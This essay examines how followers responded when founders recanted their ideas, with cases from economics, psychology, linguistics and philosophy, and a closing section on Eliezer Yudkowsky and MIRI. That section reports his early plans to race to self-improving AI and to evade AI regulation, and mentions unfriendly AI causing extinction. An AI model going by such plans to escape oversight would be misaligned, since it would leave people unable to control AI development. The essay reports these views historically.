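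Hicks turned against the IS-LM model in an article published in the winter of 1980–81. In a passage quoted in Asymptosis' *IS-LM*, he called it a "classroom gadget" and thought it was useful beyond that only for a narrow kind of analysis. According to the HET Website, he objected that one curve describes investment and saving over a period, such as a year, while the other describes how much money people decide to hold at a particular moment. The point where the curves cross could describe the whole year only if the money market stayed in balance throughout and people's expectations for the year came true. But people hold spare money largely because they do not know what will happen. Richard Kahn and Joan Robinson, who had both worked with Keynes, also complained that the model left out uncertainty.

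The model stayed in textbooks despite this criticism. Nearly every economist takes intermediate macroeconomics, where IS–LM has long been the main tool, and so learns to think about policy with the same two curves. A teacher who dropped the diagram would leave students unable to follow much of what other economists say, and would need another way to show in one lecture how government spending and the money supply interact. Hicks wanted economists to pay closer attention to the order in which events happen, which is harder to show in a diagram.

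Hicks's reputation may also have worked against him. According to *Hicks on Time and Money* (1984), people remember him for his early contributions to neoclassical economics, the tradition he later criticised.

From the 1970s onward, many researchers moved from IS-LM to models that derive the behaviour of the economy from the choices of households and firms, though mostly not because of Hicks. His recantation has been more useful to opponents of both approaches. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Sir John and Maynard Would Have Rejected the IS-LM Framework* praises Paul Krugman for criticising the newer models, then asks why he did not mention that Hicks had disowned the older one.

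Whether teachers were right to keep using the IS-LM model depends on what they use it for. Hicks's objection shows that it describes an economy moving through time poorly, but a simplified model can still give a useful first answer about which way income or interest rates will move. Hicks conceded this when he accepted the model as a classroom tool. Some recent textbooks have replaced the LM curve with a rule for how the central bank sets interest rates, because central banks now set a rate rather than a quantity of money. Changes in central banking may therefore have altered what students learn more than Hicks's change of mind did.

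### Carney, Cuddy and power posing

In 2010 the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published an experiment with 42 people. For two minutes, some held expansive "high-power" poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, while the rest held closed, hunched ones. The researchers reported that those in expansive poses had more testosterone and less cortisol, a stress hormone, felt more powerful and took more risks in a gambling task. Cuddy's 2012 TED talk on the subject had more than 36 million views by October 2016, according to Michigan Public's *'Power Poses' Co-Author* (2016).

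In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues published a similar experiment with 200 people. Those who held expansive poses again said they felt more powerful, but the poses had no effect on their hormones or the risks they took. Carney, Cuddy and Yap replied by listing 33 earlier experiments that supported them in some way. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn analysed the statistical results of those experiments and found that they looked like what selective reporting would produce if the poses did nothing.

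On 25 September 2016, Carney posted the statement that prompted the Loss-of-Confidence Project, saying that she no longer believed the power pose effects were real. She wrote that contrary evidence had been mounting since early 2015, according to the text reproduced in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*. She also disclosed that the researchers had checked their results after each batch of participants while deciding whether to run more, and that they had asked several questions about feelings of power but reported only the ones that worked. Both practices are forms of p-hacking, and readers of the original article could not have known about them.

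She did not ask for a retraction. She said the team had done the work in good faith, according to Retraction Watch's *Yes, "power pose" study is flawed, but shouldn't be retracted* (2016). Decision Science News welcomed her statement, remarking that good scientists change their views when the evidence changes. That reaction agrees with a survey described in the Association for Psychological Science's *On the Right Side of Being Wrong*, in which nearly 4,800 US adults thought better of the ethics and ability of scientists who acknowledged a failed replication than of those who criticised it.

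Cuddy, who had done more than anyone to make power posing famous, disagreed and replied within days. Friedman (2016) quotes her as saying that Carney's statement had surprised her. According to Fortune (2016), she now defended a slightly narrower claim, that expansive postures make people feel more powerful. Fortune also reported that she had received an advance of about $1 million for a book on the topic and regularly spoke at business events.

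Cuddy conceded a lot when she replaced the old claim with the new one. The advice to stand tall before an interview still makes sense if people only need to feel more confident. But the original article was remarkable because it seemed to show that two minutes of posing could change a person's hormones and behaviour, and the narrower claim does not cover hormones.

Later evidence supports the narrower claim better than it supports either the original article or Carney's complete rejection. In 2017, researchers pooled several preregistered experiments, whose methods had been fixed in advance, and found that expansive postures did make people feel more powerful. The evidence was weaker for participants who had not heard of power posing, so some of those who had may have said what they thought the experimenters expected. In many experiments, researchers also compared expansive postures only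 with hunched ones, without a neutral group, so hunching may make people feel worse while standing tall does nothing.

The hormone results have not held up. TED's page of corrections and updates, *Amy Cuddy's "Your body language may shape who you are"*, describes Carney's statement and the failed replications, as well as other studies that found benefits. Probably few of the millions who watched the talk have read the page.

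Cuddy had far more to lose financially than Carney, so her continued support is weak evidence. But her incentives don't show that she was wrong, and more data supported her on feelings of power than Carney acknowledged.

### Chomsky and deep structure

Noam Chomsky founded generative grammar, the attempt to write down the rules that let people produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he proposed that every sentence has a deep structure, which determines its meaning, and a surface structure, which is close to what people say. Rules called transformations derive the surface structure from the deep structure.

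The idea explained some otherwise puzzling facts. "Mary is eager to please" and "Mary is easy to please" look alike, but in the first Mary does the pleasing, and in the second other people please Mary. In Chomsky's theory, the sentences have different deep structures, which transformations turn into similar surface structures.

Other sentences caused trouble, such as "Everyone in the room knows two languages" and "Two languages are known by everyone in the room." These were supposed to have nearly the same deep structure, but many speakers take the second to mean that everyone knows the same two languages, while the first allows each person to know a different pair. If so, surface structure also affects meaning. Chomsky accepted this in essays from around 1970, which he collected in *Studies on Semantics in Generative Grammar*.

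Some of Chomsky's most talented followers disagreed with his change of mind. George Lakoff, James McCawley, Paul Postal and John Ross had liked the idea that transformations leave meaning unchanged, and they extended it by making the underlying structures more and more abstract, until these were simply representations of meaning and a separate deep structure seemed unnecessary. They became known as generative semanticists and fought with Chomsky's supporters into the 1970s. Chomsky kept deep structure as a separate level, as in the 1965 theory, but no longer thought that it alone determined meaning. His opponents kept that theory's link between underlying structure and meaning but dropped the separate level.

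Chomsky eventually dropped the level of deep structure as well. In the minimalist program, which he developed in the early 1990s, a single operation called Merge builds a sentence by repeatedly joining two items into a larger one. What linguists used to treat as movement is Merge applied to something already inside the structure. Building and moving can therefore alternate, so there is never a complete deep structure. Faculty of Language (2015), a blog by minimalist linguists, says that "we" have abandoned deep structure and that the newer machinery looks more like Chomsky's work from before 1965.

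Many linguists followed Chomsky through each of these changes, but others left to build theories without transformations. Joan Bresnan, a former student of Chomsky's, developed lexical-functional grammar with Ronald Kaplan, and Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag developed head-driven phrase structure grammar. Both are still in use, and neither simply preserves the 1965 theory.

In *Minimalism* (2024), Chomsky presents the minimalist program as a new form of the search for simple explanations that motivated his earliest work. He does not describe any of his changes to the theory as a recantation. *A Whig History of Generative Grammar*, by a supporter, also treats about seventy years of research as one project. In Lakatos's terms, both works place deep structure in the protective belt and limit the core to the claim that the human mind has a built-in capacity for grammar. That fairly describes what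 Chomsky kept, but it is easier to say in hindsight, because in 1965 deep structure was central to the theory, and linguists who had built on it had to start again.

Evidence was easy to collect, but it did less to settle these disputes than one might expect. Any linguist can ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right or what it means, but the answers need interpretation. *The History of Syntax* gives the example "The patient that the doctor that the nurse called examined recovered", which follows the rules of English but which most readers can't understand. Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller had argued in 1963 that such a sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable. The distinction is reasonable, but theorists can also use it to set aside judgements that don't fit their theories. Any theory of grammar, with or without deep structure, still has to explain the contrast between "eager"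 and "easy".

### What seems to have mattered

| Founder | What the founder offered instead | What others could check | What relied on the old claim | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Simpler equations without the constant | Expansion and density, but for decades not the constant itself | Eddington's and Lemaître's models | Splitting, then a revival |
| Wilson | Direct models of how genes spread | The new model, and decades of data on animals | A large research field | Keeping the old claim |
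| Hicks | Closer attention to time, with no simple diagram | The model's logic | Most intermediate courses | Keeping it in teaching |
| Carney | Disbelief | Larger experiments | A book, a talk and Cuddy's career | Splitting, with Cuddy on a narrower claim |
| Chomsky | A new framework each time | Speakers' judgements, open to interpretation | Research programmes and courses | Updating by many, while others founded rival schools |

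A replacement theory seems to help a founder most when it makes other people's work easier. Einstein and de Sitter's model gave astronomers only two numbers to measure. Chomsky's followers always had a new framework to work in and plenty of unsolved problems. Hicks would have replaced a tool that teachers used every week with something harder. Wilson also offered a replacement, but most biologists rejected it because inclusive fitness already explained much of what they observed and the new model failed when others examined it.

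Independent evidence had the clearest effect where it bore directly on the claim. Ranehill's experiment measured the same hormones as the original power-posing study, and by 2016 one of the original authors had given up the claim. In cosmology, nobody could measure the cosmological constant in 1931, so researchers kept or dropped it according to taste and convenience, and the disagreement lasted until the 1990s. In economics, critics of the IS–LM model made a logical argument, which teachers could accept while still using the diagram in class.

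The influence of career interests is harder to assess, because people who have spent decades on a theory usually know the most about it. The biologists who signed the reply to Wilson had a stake in inclusive fitness, but they also knew which of its predictions had come true. Lemaître had built his own model around the cosmological constant and was right to keep it. A stake in a claim is a reason to examine someone's arguments more carefully, but it does not predict who was wrong in these cases.

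The founder's authority seems to have had surprisingly little effect. Wilson was probably the world's most famous expert on ants and Hicks had invented the IS-LM diagram, but neither persuaded most of the people who used their ideas. Chomsky is the main exception, but he never told his followers that their project was a mistake.

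## Case histories from philosophy

When Dana Carney rejected power posing, readers learned how the researchers had picked their measures. A philosopher who rejects their own argument seldom has new information like this to disclose, because the premises and reasoning were already in print. A founder's change of mind should therefore influence followers even less in philosophy than in science, provided that the followers judge the argument for themselves. Hilary Putnam, Frank Jackson and Ludwig Wittgenstein each wrote a famous work of philosophy and later argued against it.

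### Putnam and functionalism

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states. Pain might be a certain kind of nerve activity, just as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam agreed that the proposal made sense but thought it was probably false.

For the theory to be true, every creature in pain must share a physical state that no creature incapable of pain could have. These creatures include mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any alien that can suffer. Putnam granted that such a shared state was possible, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved very similar eyes. But the theory covers every mental state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one does. Philosophers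 use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that physically different systems can be in the same mental state.

Putnam's alternative, functionalism, defines a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Putnam described these roles with a machine table, which lists the probability of each output and next state for every combination of internal state and input. Part of the table for an imaginary animal might read: "In state 1, if something burns the skin, pull away and go to state 2 with a probability of 95%." State 2 is whatever occupies that place in the table. It could be a pattern of nerve activity or voltages in a chip, and Putnam pointed out that even a soul could have such states. People recognise hunger in other species by how the animals behave, and similar behaviour is stronger evidence of similar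 organisation than of similar chemistry.

Putnam rejected functionalism in *Representation and Reality* (1988), partly because of a thought experiment he had published in the 1970s. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that its lakes and wells contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1611, before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both think, "There is water in this well." Their brains are identical, apart from the water in them, yet the man on Earth is thinking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If a thought were only a computational state of the brain, they would be having the same thought. Putnam concluded that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, a view called externalism.

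Ian Hacking, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1989, observed that this argument relies on the fine details of Putnam's theory of words like "water", though many readers would accept the conclusion anyway.

Putnam also used multiple realisability to argue against his own theory. *Hilary Putnam (1926–2016)* (Anderson, 2016) explains that two people can share a belief without sharing its functional properties. A botanist and a child may both believe that there is an elm in the garden, although they recognise elms in different ways and would draw different conclusions from finding one. The belief then corresponds to no single state in a machine table, just as hunger may correspond to no single chemical state.

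A third argument was a proof that, in a sense, everything has every functional organisation. Suppose a program switches between states A and B once a minute. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If someone labels its states in the odd minutes "A" and those in the even minutes "B", the rock has run the program. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* explains why this threatens David Chalmers's thesis that the right computational structure is enough for a mind, because if every object has that structure, rocks have minds too. Chalmers replied that the rock matches the program only for the sequence of states it happened to go through. To run a program, a system would also have to respond correctly to other inputs and from other starting states, and nothing about the rock guarantees that.

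Functionalists answered the Twin Earth argument by extending the role of a mental state beyond the head. On this "long-armed" version, a thought is about water partly because water causes it and it leads people to drink water, so the two men are in different functional states. Putnam had considered a reply of this kind in 1988 and was not satisfied with it. Jeff Buechner defended the computational version of functionalism in a 2008 book. Hensel and Miłkowski report in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* that Buechner concluded that none of the arguments by Putnam and other critics succeeds.

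Philosophers disagree about how much Putnam's rejection mattered. Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, holds him largely responsible for the theory's demise, while Anderson calls functionalism the dominant theory of mind for over forty years. They are partly talking about different theories, since most functionalists had moved from machine tables to a looser account based on causes and effects, which need not treat the mind as a computer program. Hacking, writing in the London Review of Books, expected the book to trouble cognitive scientists less than they might fear, because they used functionalism as an "off-duty philosophy of mind" and had never shared Putnam's wish for one theory of everything. On this view, functionalism was a core claim for some philosophers, but most laboratory work could go on without it.

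Putnam later partly returned to functionalism. In *What Wiki Doesn't Know About Me* (2014), he calls himself a "liberal functionalist". He again thought that having the right functional capacities matters and that the material does not, but he no longer required those capacities to be inside the head or to be computations. He also allowed descriptions of them to use notions such as "refers to". Philosophers who had repaired functionalism instead of abandoning it in 1988 were therefore closer to his final view than those who had followed him in rejecting it completely. This does not make them right, but it does show the risk of following a founder whose views are still changing.

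In 1976 Hilary Putnam announced that metaphysical realism, a position he had held himself, was incoherent. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that the world is a certain way regardless of how anyone thinks about it. His former student Michael Devitt responded with a paper called "The Renegade Putnam". In the 1990s Putnam also gave up the position that had replaced his realism. According to Prospect's obituary, the two sides in an important debate were sometimes Putnam at different times. He credited another former student, Ned Block, with persuading him that he had been wrong to dismiss talk of qualia, the felt qualities of experiences.

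### Jackson and Mary's room

Jackson made his best-known argument in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red, and inferred that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false.

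Byrne (2006), in *There's Something About Mary*, a review of an anthology with that title, sets the argument out in detail. It has four premises:

1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colours and colour experiences.
2. If physicalism is true, anyone who knew those facts could in principle work out all the other facts about colours and colour experiences by reasoning alone.
3. When she leaves the room, Mary learns something that she could not have worked out inside it.
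4. What she learns is a fact.

If all four premises are true, there are facts about colour experience that she could not work out from the physical facts, so physicalism is false. Philosophers have denied each premise.

| Premise denied | What the critic says instead | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lectures on physics leave out some physical facts, such as what matter is like in itself | Daniel Stoljar |
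| 2 | Physical facts can settle what an experience is like even if nobody could deduce it from them | Brian Loar, Michael Tye |
| 3 | Someone who really knew everything physical would learn nothing | Daniel Dennett |
| 4 | Mary gains an ability, or becomes acquainted with red, but learns no new fact | David Lewis, Earl Conee and, later, Jackson |

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument in the late 1990s. He first came to doubt the view he had combined it with in 1982, that qualia have no effects on the physical world. In "Postscript on Qualia" (1998), he pointed out that people know what seeing red is like because seeing it leaves traces in memory. If qualia had no physical effects, they could not leave those traces or be the source of that knowledge. In "Mind and Illusion" (2003), he wrote that he had once sided with intuition against science but had "capitulated". He now thought the interesting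 task was to find out why such a persuasive argument goes wrong.

His diagnosis relied on representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world. When Mary looks at a tomato, her experience represents something in front of her as red and round. The redness she notices is a property her experience attributes to the tomato, and it would do so even if she were hallucinating the tomato. People who think Mary learns a fact often put it as "seeing red is like *this*". In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson objects that "there is nothing suitable to be the referent of the demonstrative", meaning that the experience has no special property for "this" to pick out. In his view, Mary gains only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow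 had already said so, but Jackson could not see how anyone could have known they were right without representationalism.

Jackson never gave up the second premise, which he had defended with an analogy. Nobody can deduce by reasoning alone that water covers most of the planet if they know only that H₂O does. But the conclusion follows if they also know that H₂O is the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and oceans. He thought a complete enough physical account would likewise imply what seeing red is like.

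Jackson's recantation was of little use to physicalists who reject the second premise, since they already had an answer to the Mary argument. Opponents of physicalism such as Chalmers agree with Jackson about the second premise but deny that representationalism explains the experience away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Martine Nida-Rümelin, Brie Gertler and Torin Alter as other defenders of the argument. Alter, who published a book on it in 2023, has replied to Jackson's later view. The encyclopedia suggests that a representationalist version of the argument might be as forceful as the original. It also questions why representationalism led Jackson to say that Mary gains abilities, when he could have said that she learns nothing.

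Byrne finds a different fault in the argument, one that Jackson's recantation does not depend on. Imagine a monkey called Fred, a superb logician who knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. Mathematicians can prove that there are exactly seventeen plane symmetry groups, the kinds of symmetry that a repeating flat pattern can have. It therefore follows, without further observation, that there are as many peanuts as groups. But Fred can't reach this conclusion, because he has no idea what a symmetry group is. Similarly, Mary may be unable to deduce what red is like only because, inside the room, she lacks the concept she would need to think about it. The argument therefore needs the further premise that Mary can already think the relevant thought, which a physicalist has no reason to grant.

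### Wittgenstein's two books

Wittgenstein's reversal was wider than Putnam's or Jackson's because it concerned how language works in general. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), he argued that a meaningful sentence is a picture of a possible situation. Its names stand for objects, and the way the names fit together shows how the objects would be arranged if the sentence were true. Complex sentences are built from elementary ones, and their truth depends only on which elementary ones are true. Anything that does not picture a possible situation, including most of philosophy, says nothing. Wittgenstein believed he had solved the problems of philosophy in all essentials and left the subject to teach in village schools.

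Wittgenstein's theory in the *Tractatus* requires elementary sentences to be independent, so that any combination of truth and falsity among them is possible. For two sentences there are four combinations: both true, only the first true, only the second true, and both false. But "This spot is red all over" and "This spot is green all over" can't both be true, which leaves three. Wittgenstein assumed at the time that such sentences were not elementary and that further analysis would uncover a hidden contradiction between them. By 1929, when he returned to Cambridge, he had decided that no analysis would do this. In "Some Remarks on Logical Form", published that year, he allowed elementary sentences to exclude one another.

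Wittgenstein eventually gave up much more. The *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, begins with a builder who calls out "slab" or "block" so that an assistant will bring one. Knowing what the words mean here means knowing what to do with them. People also use language to joke, pray, guess riddles and give thanks, and Wittgenstein denied that all these uses share an essence, any more than all games do. In the preface he says he had come to recognise "grave mistakes" in his first book, and he credits the criticisms of Frank Ramsey and Piero Sraffa.

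Different groups built on different stages of Wittgenstein's work. In the 1920s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, read the *Tractatus* together sentence by sentence. They took from it the view that logic has no factual content, and combined this with their own view that a factual claim must be testable by experience. In Cambridge in the 1930s, students such as Norman Malcolm learned Wittgenstein's newer ideas from his lectures and from notes he dictated. After *Philosophical Investigations* appeared in 1953, many philosophers, especially in Britain, took up his method of dissolving philosophical problems by looking closely at how people use words.

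The split arose partly because Wittgenstein published almost no philosophy between 1929 and his death in 1951. For over twenty years, most people outside his circle could study only the *Tractatus*, the book he was criticising. Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, talked with him regularly and set out to write an accessible account of the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein kept changing his mind, so the plan kept changing, and the book did not appear until after both men had died. Others knew the later work and disliked it. Bertrand Russell, who had taught Wittgenstein and written the introduction to the *Tractatus*, wrote in 1959 that the later Wittgenstein seemed to have "grown tired of serious thinking".

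Some readers deny that the break was so sharp. Near the end of the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein says that anyone who understands him will recognise his sentences as nonsense and throw them away, like a ladder after climbing it. Traditional interpreters think the nonsense was meant to convey truths that nobody can state. Cora Diamond and James Conant take the remark more literally. They think that the book's apparent theory of language is an illusion it tries to free readers from, and that Wittgenstein therefore kept much the same aim throughout his life and mainly changed his method. P. M. S. Hacker objects that in later years Wittgenstein repeatedly described the doctrines of the *Tractatus* as views he had once held.

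The example of the coloured spot partly favours Hacker, because Wittgenstein would have had little reason to worry about whether elementary sentences are independent if he had never believed that they were. Diamond and Conant can reply that he held some assumptions without realising it. If so, he really did reverse his view, even though his aim continued. Wittgenstein did not want people to forget the first book. In the preface to the *Investigations*, he says he had thought of publishing the two together, because readers could see the new thoughts in the right light only against the background of the old ones.

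### What the PhilPapers surveys can show

The PhilPapers surveys collected professional philosophers' views in 2009 and 2020. In the first, 931 philosophers from 99 departments answered 30 questions. In the second, 1,785 people, or 23% of those invited, answered at least 50 of 100 questions. To measure change, the organisers compared the 2009 answers with those from 100 similar departments in 2020.

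| View accepted or leaned towards | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | All respondents, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5% | 57.4% | 51.9% |
| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.1% | 25.8% | 32.1% |
| Externalism about mental content | 51.1% | 50.2% | 58.1% |
| Functionalism about consciousness | Not asked | — | 33.0% |
| Preference for the later Wittgenstein | Not asked | — | 57.5% |
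| Preference for the early Wittgenstein | Not asked | — | 24.6% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the other two because it leaves out people who skipped a question or did not know the subject, and includes those who chose more than one answer.

Thirty-two years after Putnam rejected functionalism, a third of survey respondents still favoured it as a theory of consciousness. It was the most popular option, ahead of dualism at 22% and the view that conscious states are brain states at 13%. But Putnam's Twin Earth argument concerned what people believe and mean, not consciousness, and someone could be a functionalist about one and not the other. Externalism, the conclusion that helped lead Putnam to reject functionalism, was even more popular. The totals don't show how many people hold both views, as long-armed functionalists do.

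None of the survey questions was about Mary. About a third of respondents rejected physicalism, but they may have had reasons other than the Mary argument, and a physicalist may still think the argument worth studying. Jackson's later view depends on representationalism, which only 39% accepted or leaned towards as a theory of perception in 2020. Respondents who preferred the later Wittgenstein to the early one did not necessarily agree with him.

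The surveys cannot show what effect any of the three reversals had, because all three came before the first survey in 2009 and nobody asked respondents why they held their views. Among people who answered both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. The organisers think this supports the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. The support is weak, because the totals would stay the same if ten physicalists became dualists and ten dualists became physicalists.

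### Why the arguments survived

One explanation is that readers judged the arguments on their merits. A published argument does not depend on its author's testimony, so a reader who still finds its premises convincing can reasonably continue to accept it. If this explanation is right, we would expect defenders to answer the author's new objections and change the theory where an objection succeeds. Functionalists did both. Chalmers specified what running a program requires, and others extended functional roles to include the environment. Alter has also replied in detail to Jackson's representationalism.

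An abandoned argument can also survive because it is useful to attack. Byrne sorts 17 of the anthology's essays by their response to the argument about Mary. Twelve deny one of its premises. Five accept the conclusion, and two of those are papers Jackson later disowned. The editors wanted to represent every kind of reply, so this is not a fair sample of opinion, but critics did write most of the literature they chose from. The argument is useful to critics because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and physicalists who do so discover how much they disagree with each other.

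Criticism may do more to preserve an argument than agreement does. If a hundred philosophers publish refutations of it, students will have to learn it to follow the debate. The supporters who write about it may also be unrepresentative of philosophers as a whole. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion who gave a definite answer accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. People may specialise in a subject because they already hold a certain view, so the number of recent defences of an argument is a poor guide to how many philosophers accept it.

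Teaching also keeps arguments in use. In 2015 a philosophy course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used excerpts from Putnam's *The nature of mental states*. The notes between the excerpts explain the reasoning without mentioning that Putnam had rejected functionalism in 1988, though the lecturer may have said so in class. This omission is less serious because he still thought then that mental states are not simply physical and chemical states, so students who learn the octopus argument are learning something he never renounced. Putnam also says in the journal *Daedalus* that Alan Turing's use of abstract computers as a model for the mind would be a great contribution even if it proved wrong. A teacher might give the same reason for assigning Putnam's paper.

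Teachers can keep using an argument while telling students that its author has recanted it. The anthology on Mary reprints Jackson's original papers alongside two in which he explains why he gave the argument up. Its readers therefore get a fuller record than readers of most articles on ego depletion, which leave out the failed replication. Students may still wrongly infer that experts accept the argument because it is on the syllabus, or that they don't because its author recanted.

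Functionalism seems to have survived mainly because philosophers believed it and could repair it. The Mary argument has probably survived at least as much because critics and teachers find it useful as because people believe it. The *Tractatus* has survived for both kinds of reason. Elementary logic courses still teach truth tables, which Wittgenstein helped to popularise and which work even if his picture theory of language is wrong. Many philosophers read the rest of the book mainly to understand what he later rejected.

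A comparison with an argument whose author never recanted would help separate these explanations. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules, and argued that a computer running a program understands no more than this person does. Searle defended the argument for the rest of his life, and it too has been criticized for decades. In the 2020 survey, 67% of respondents agreed that there is no understanding in such a case. A future survey could also cover Mary, and have teachers report which of the two arguments they assign and whether they think it sound. The results could show whether an argument is more widely taught or accepted when its author keeps defending it.

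## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, from 1996 to the present

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, has twice changed his mind about the purpose of an organisation he helped to start. This meant redirecting staff and donors, whereas other philosophers could keep working on functionalism after Hilary Putnam gave it up. Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build a smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. The institute later spent years on the mathematics of making such an AI safe, and since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments to stop anyone from building one.

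Yudkowsky has written at length about his early mistakes, but mostly years later, and he admits that he remembers the dates poorly. Old mailing lists and web pages preserve much of what he said at the time.

### The case for speed

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which could then create something smarter still. He argued for it on the mailing list of the Extropians, whom *a double feature on the extropians* describes as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also a member.

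In September 1998, Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a half-finished design for a program that would improve itself. He wanted to start the program without any final goal, because he expected it to work out the right one. His reasoning was roughly as follows. Let *p* be the probability that something is truly worth doing, and let *g* be how much better an AI would do it if it first became more intelligent. If nothing is worth doing, becoming more intelligent gains nothing and loses nothing. The expected gain is therefore

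*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *g*

This is positive for any *p* above zero, so the AI should act as though life has a meaning and become smart enough to discover it. That December, Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI decided nothing mattered, its reasoning would collapse and it would shut down. He called this a "fail-safe" design.

Bostrom objected the same month that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it, since some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He replied that if programmers chose the values, any mistake in them might grow as the AI became more intelligent. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to change. He thought programmers should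 make the AI seek correct answers, and that it would be immoral for them to ensure the AI was kind to people.

The next day another member of the list, Billy Brown, agreed that nobody could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying AI, but asked why anyone should build something so dangerous when a more limited tool might be enough. Yudkowsky answered that the main reason was "to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected self-replicating machines to destroy the world within a few years if nuclear war did not do it first.

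Yudkowsky changed parts of the theory over the following months. In February 1999, in *Comparative AI disasters*, he wrote that he had been "flat wrong" to assume that an AI would keep a separate goal system as it redesigned itself. In March, he told the list that his design no longer relied on objective morality, and that the AI only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct". In Lakatos's terms, he was adjusting the protective belt, because he still planned to build the AI quickly.

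Yudkowsky set out that plan on 1 January 2000 in *The Plan to Singularity*. He argued that a self-improving AI should be ready by 2010, or preferably 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Supporters, he wrote, should oppose attempts to regulate AI, or evade any regulations that passed, and might have to move the project to Australia or even China. That May, he announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought a small private team might be enough, without the open-source industry he had proposed in January.

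### What the institute was for

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the institute on 27 July 2000. In a January 2024 retrospective, the institute wrote that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. But its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, as the timeline quotes them, give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

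Documents from the early years suggest that the founders wanted AI to be Friendly and also wanted it soon. In September 2000, Atkins quoted a message in which Yudkowsky had written, "We're here to build the superintelligence." In April 2001, in an announcement that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said that the institute was studying Friendly AI but that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he explained that the institute supported Friendly AI in order "to accelerate it". As late as April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted a description of the institute as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

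The filings are also weaker evidence about July 2000 than they seem, because the word "Friendly" in them may reflect what Yudkowsky thought in 2001. The institute could not have filed its return for 2000 until the year had ended, and by April 2001 he had released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*.

The retrospective is less reliable on when the founders' thinking changed. It says the institute turned to making AI safe around 2003, but *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length treatment of that problem, came out in June 2001. In his 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls that he began to consider the problem in 2000, when Atkins was already funding the institute. He still thought he had proved that a superintelligence would do the right thing if anything was right. But it occurred to him that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless,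 and that it would be unfair to take his money for an AI that ignored this. So he started designing a fallback morality to repair what he considered a small hole in the theory.

The founders probably began by wanting to move fast, Yudkowsky added Friendliness as a safeguard within the first year, and only later did he decide that moving fast was a mistake. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which belongs to the middle stage, he wrote that most forms of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction. But he also predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project, and he saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence".

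In 2008 Yudkowsky described his 2001 self as someone who recommended Friendliness "just to be sure" and did not know whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. In the 2001 text, he expressed less doubt about the danger. The text and the recollection could both be accurate if he had accepted the argument for the risk without expecting it to happen. He says something similar when he compares his younger self to a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt.

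By August 2011 the institute was describing its past differently. In the letter that opens its *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president wrote that the institute had been a leader "in studying the impact" of advanced AI since 2000. This official history is a mild case of silent dropping, because anyone could read Yudkowsky's essays about what the institute had originally meant to do.

### Why intelligence does not settle goals

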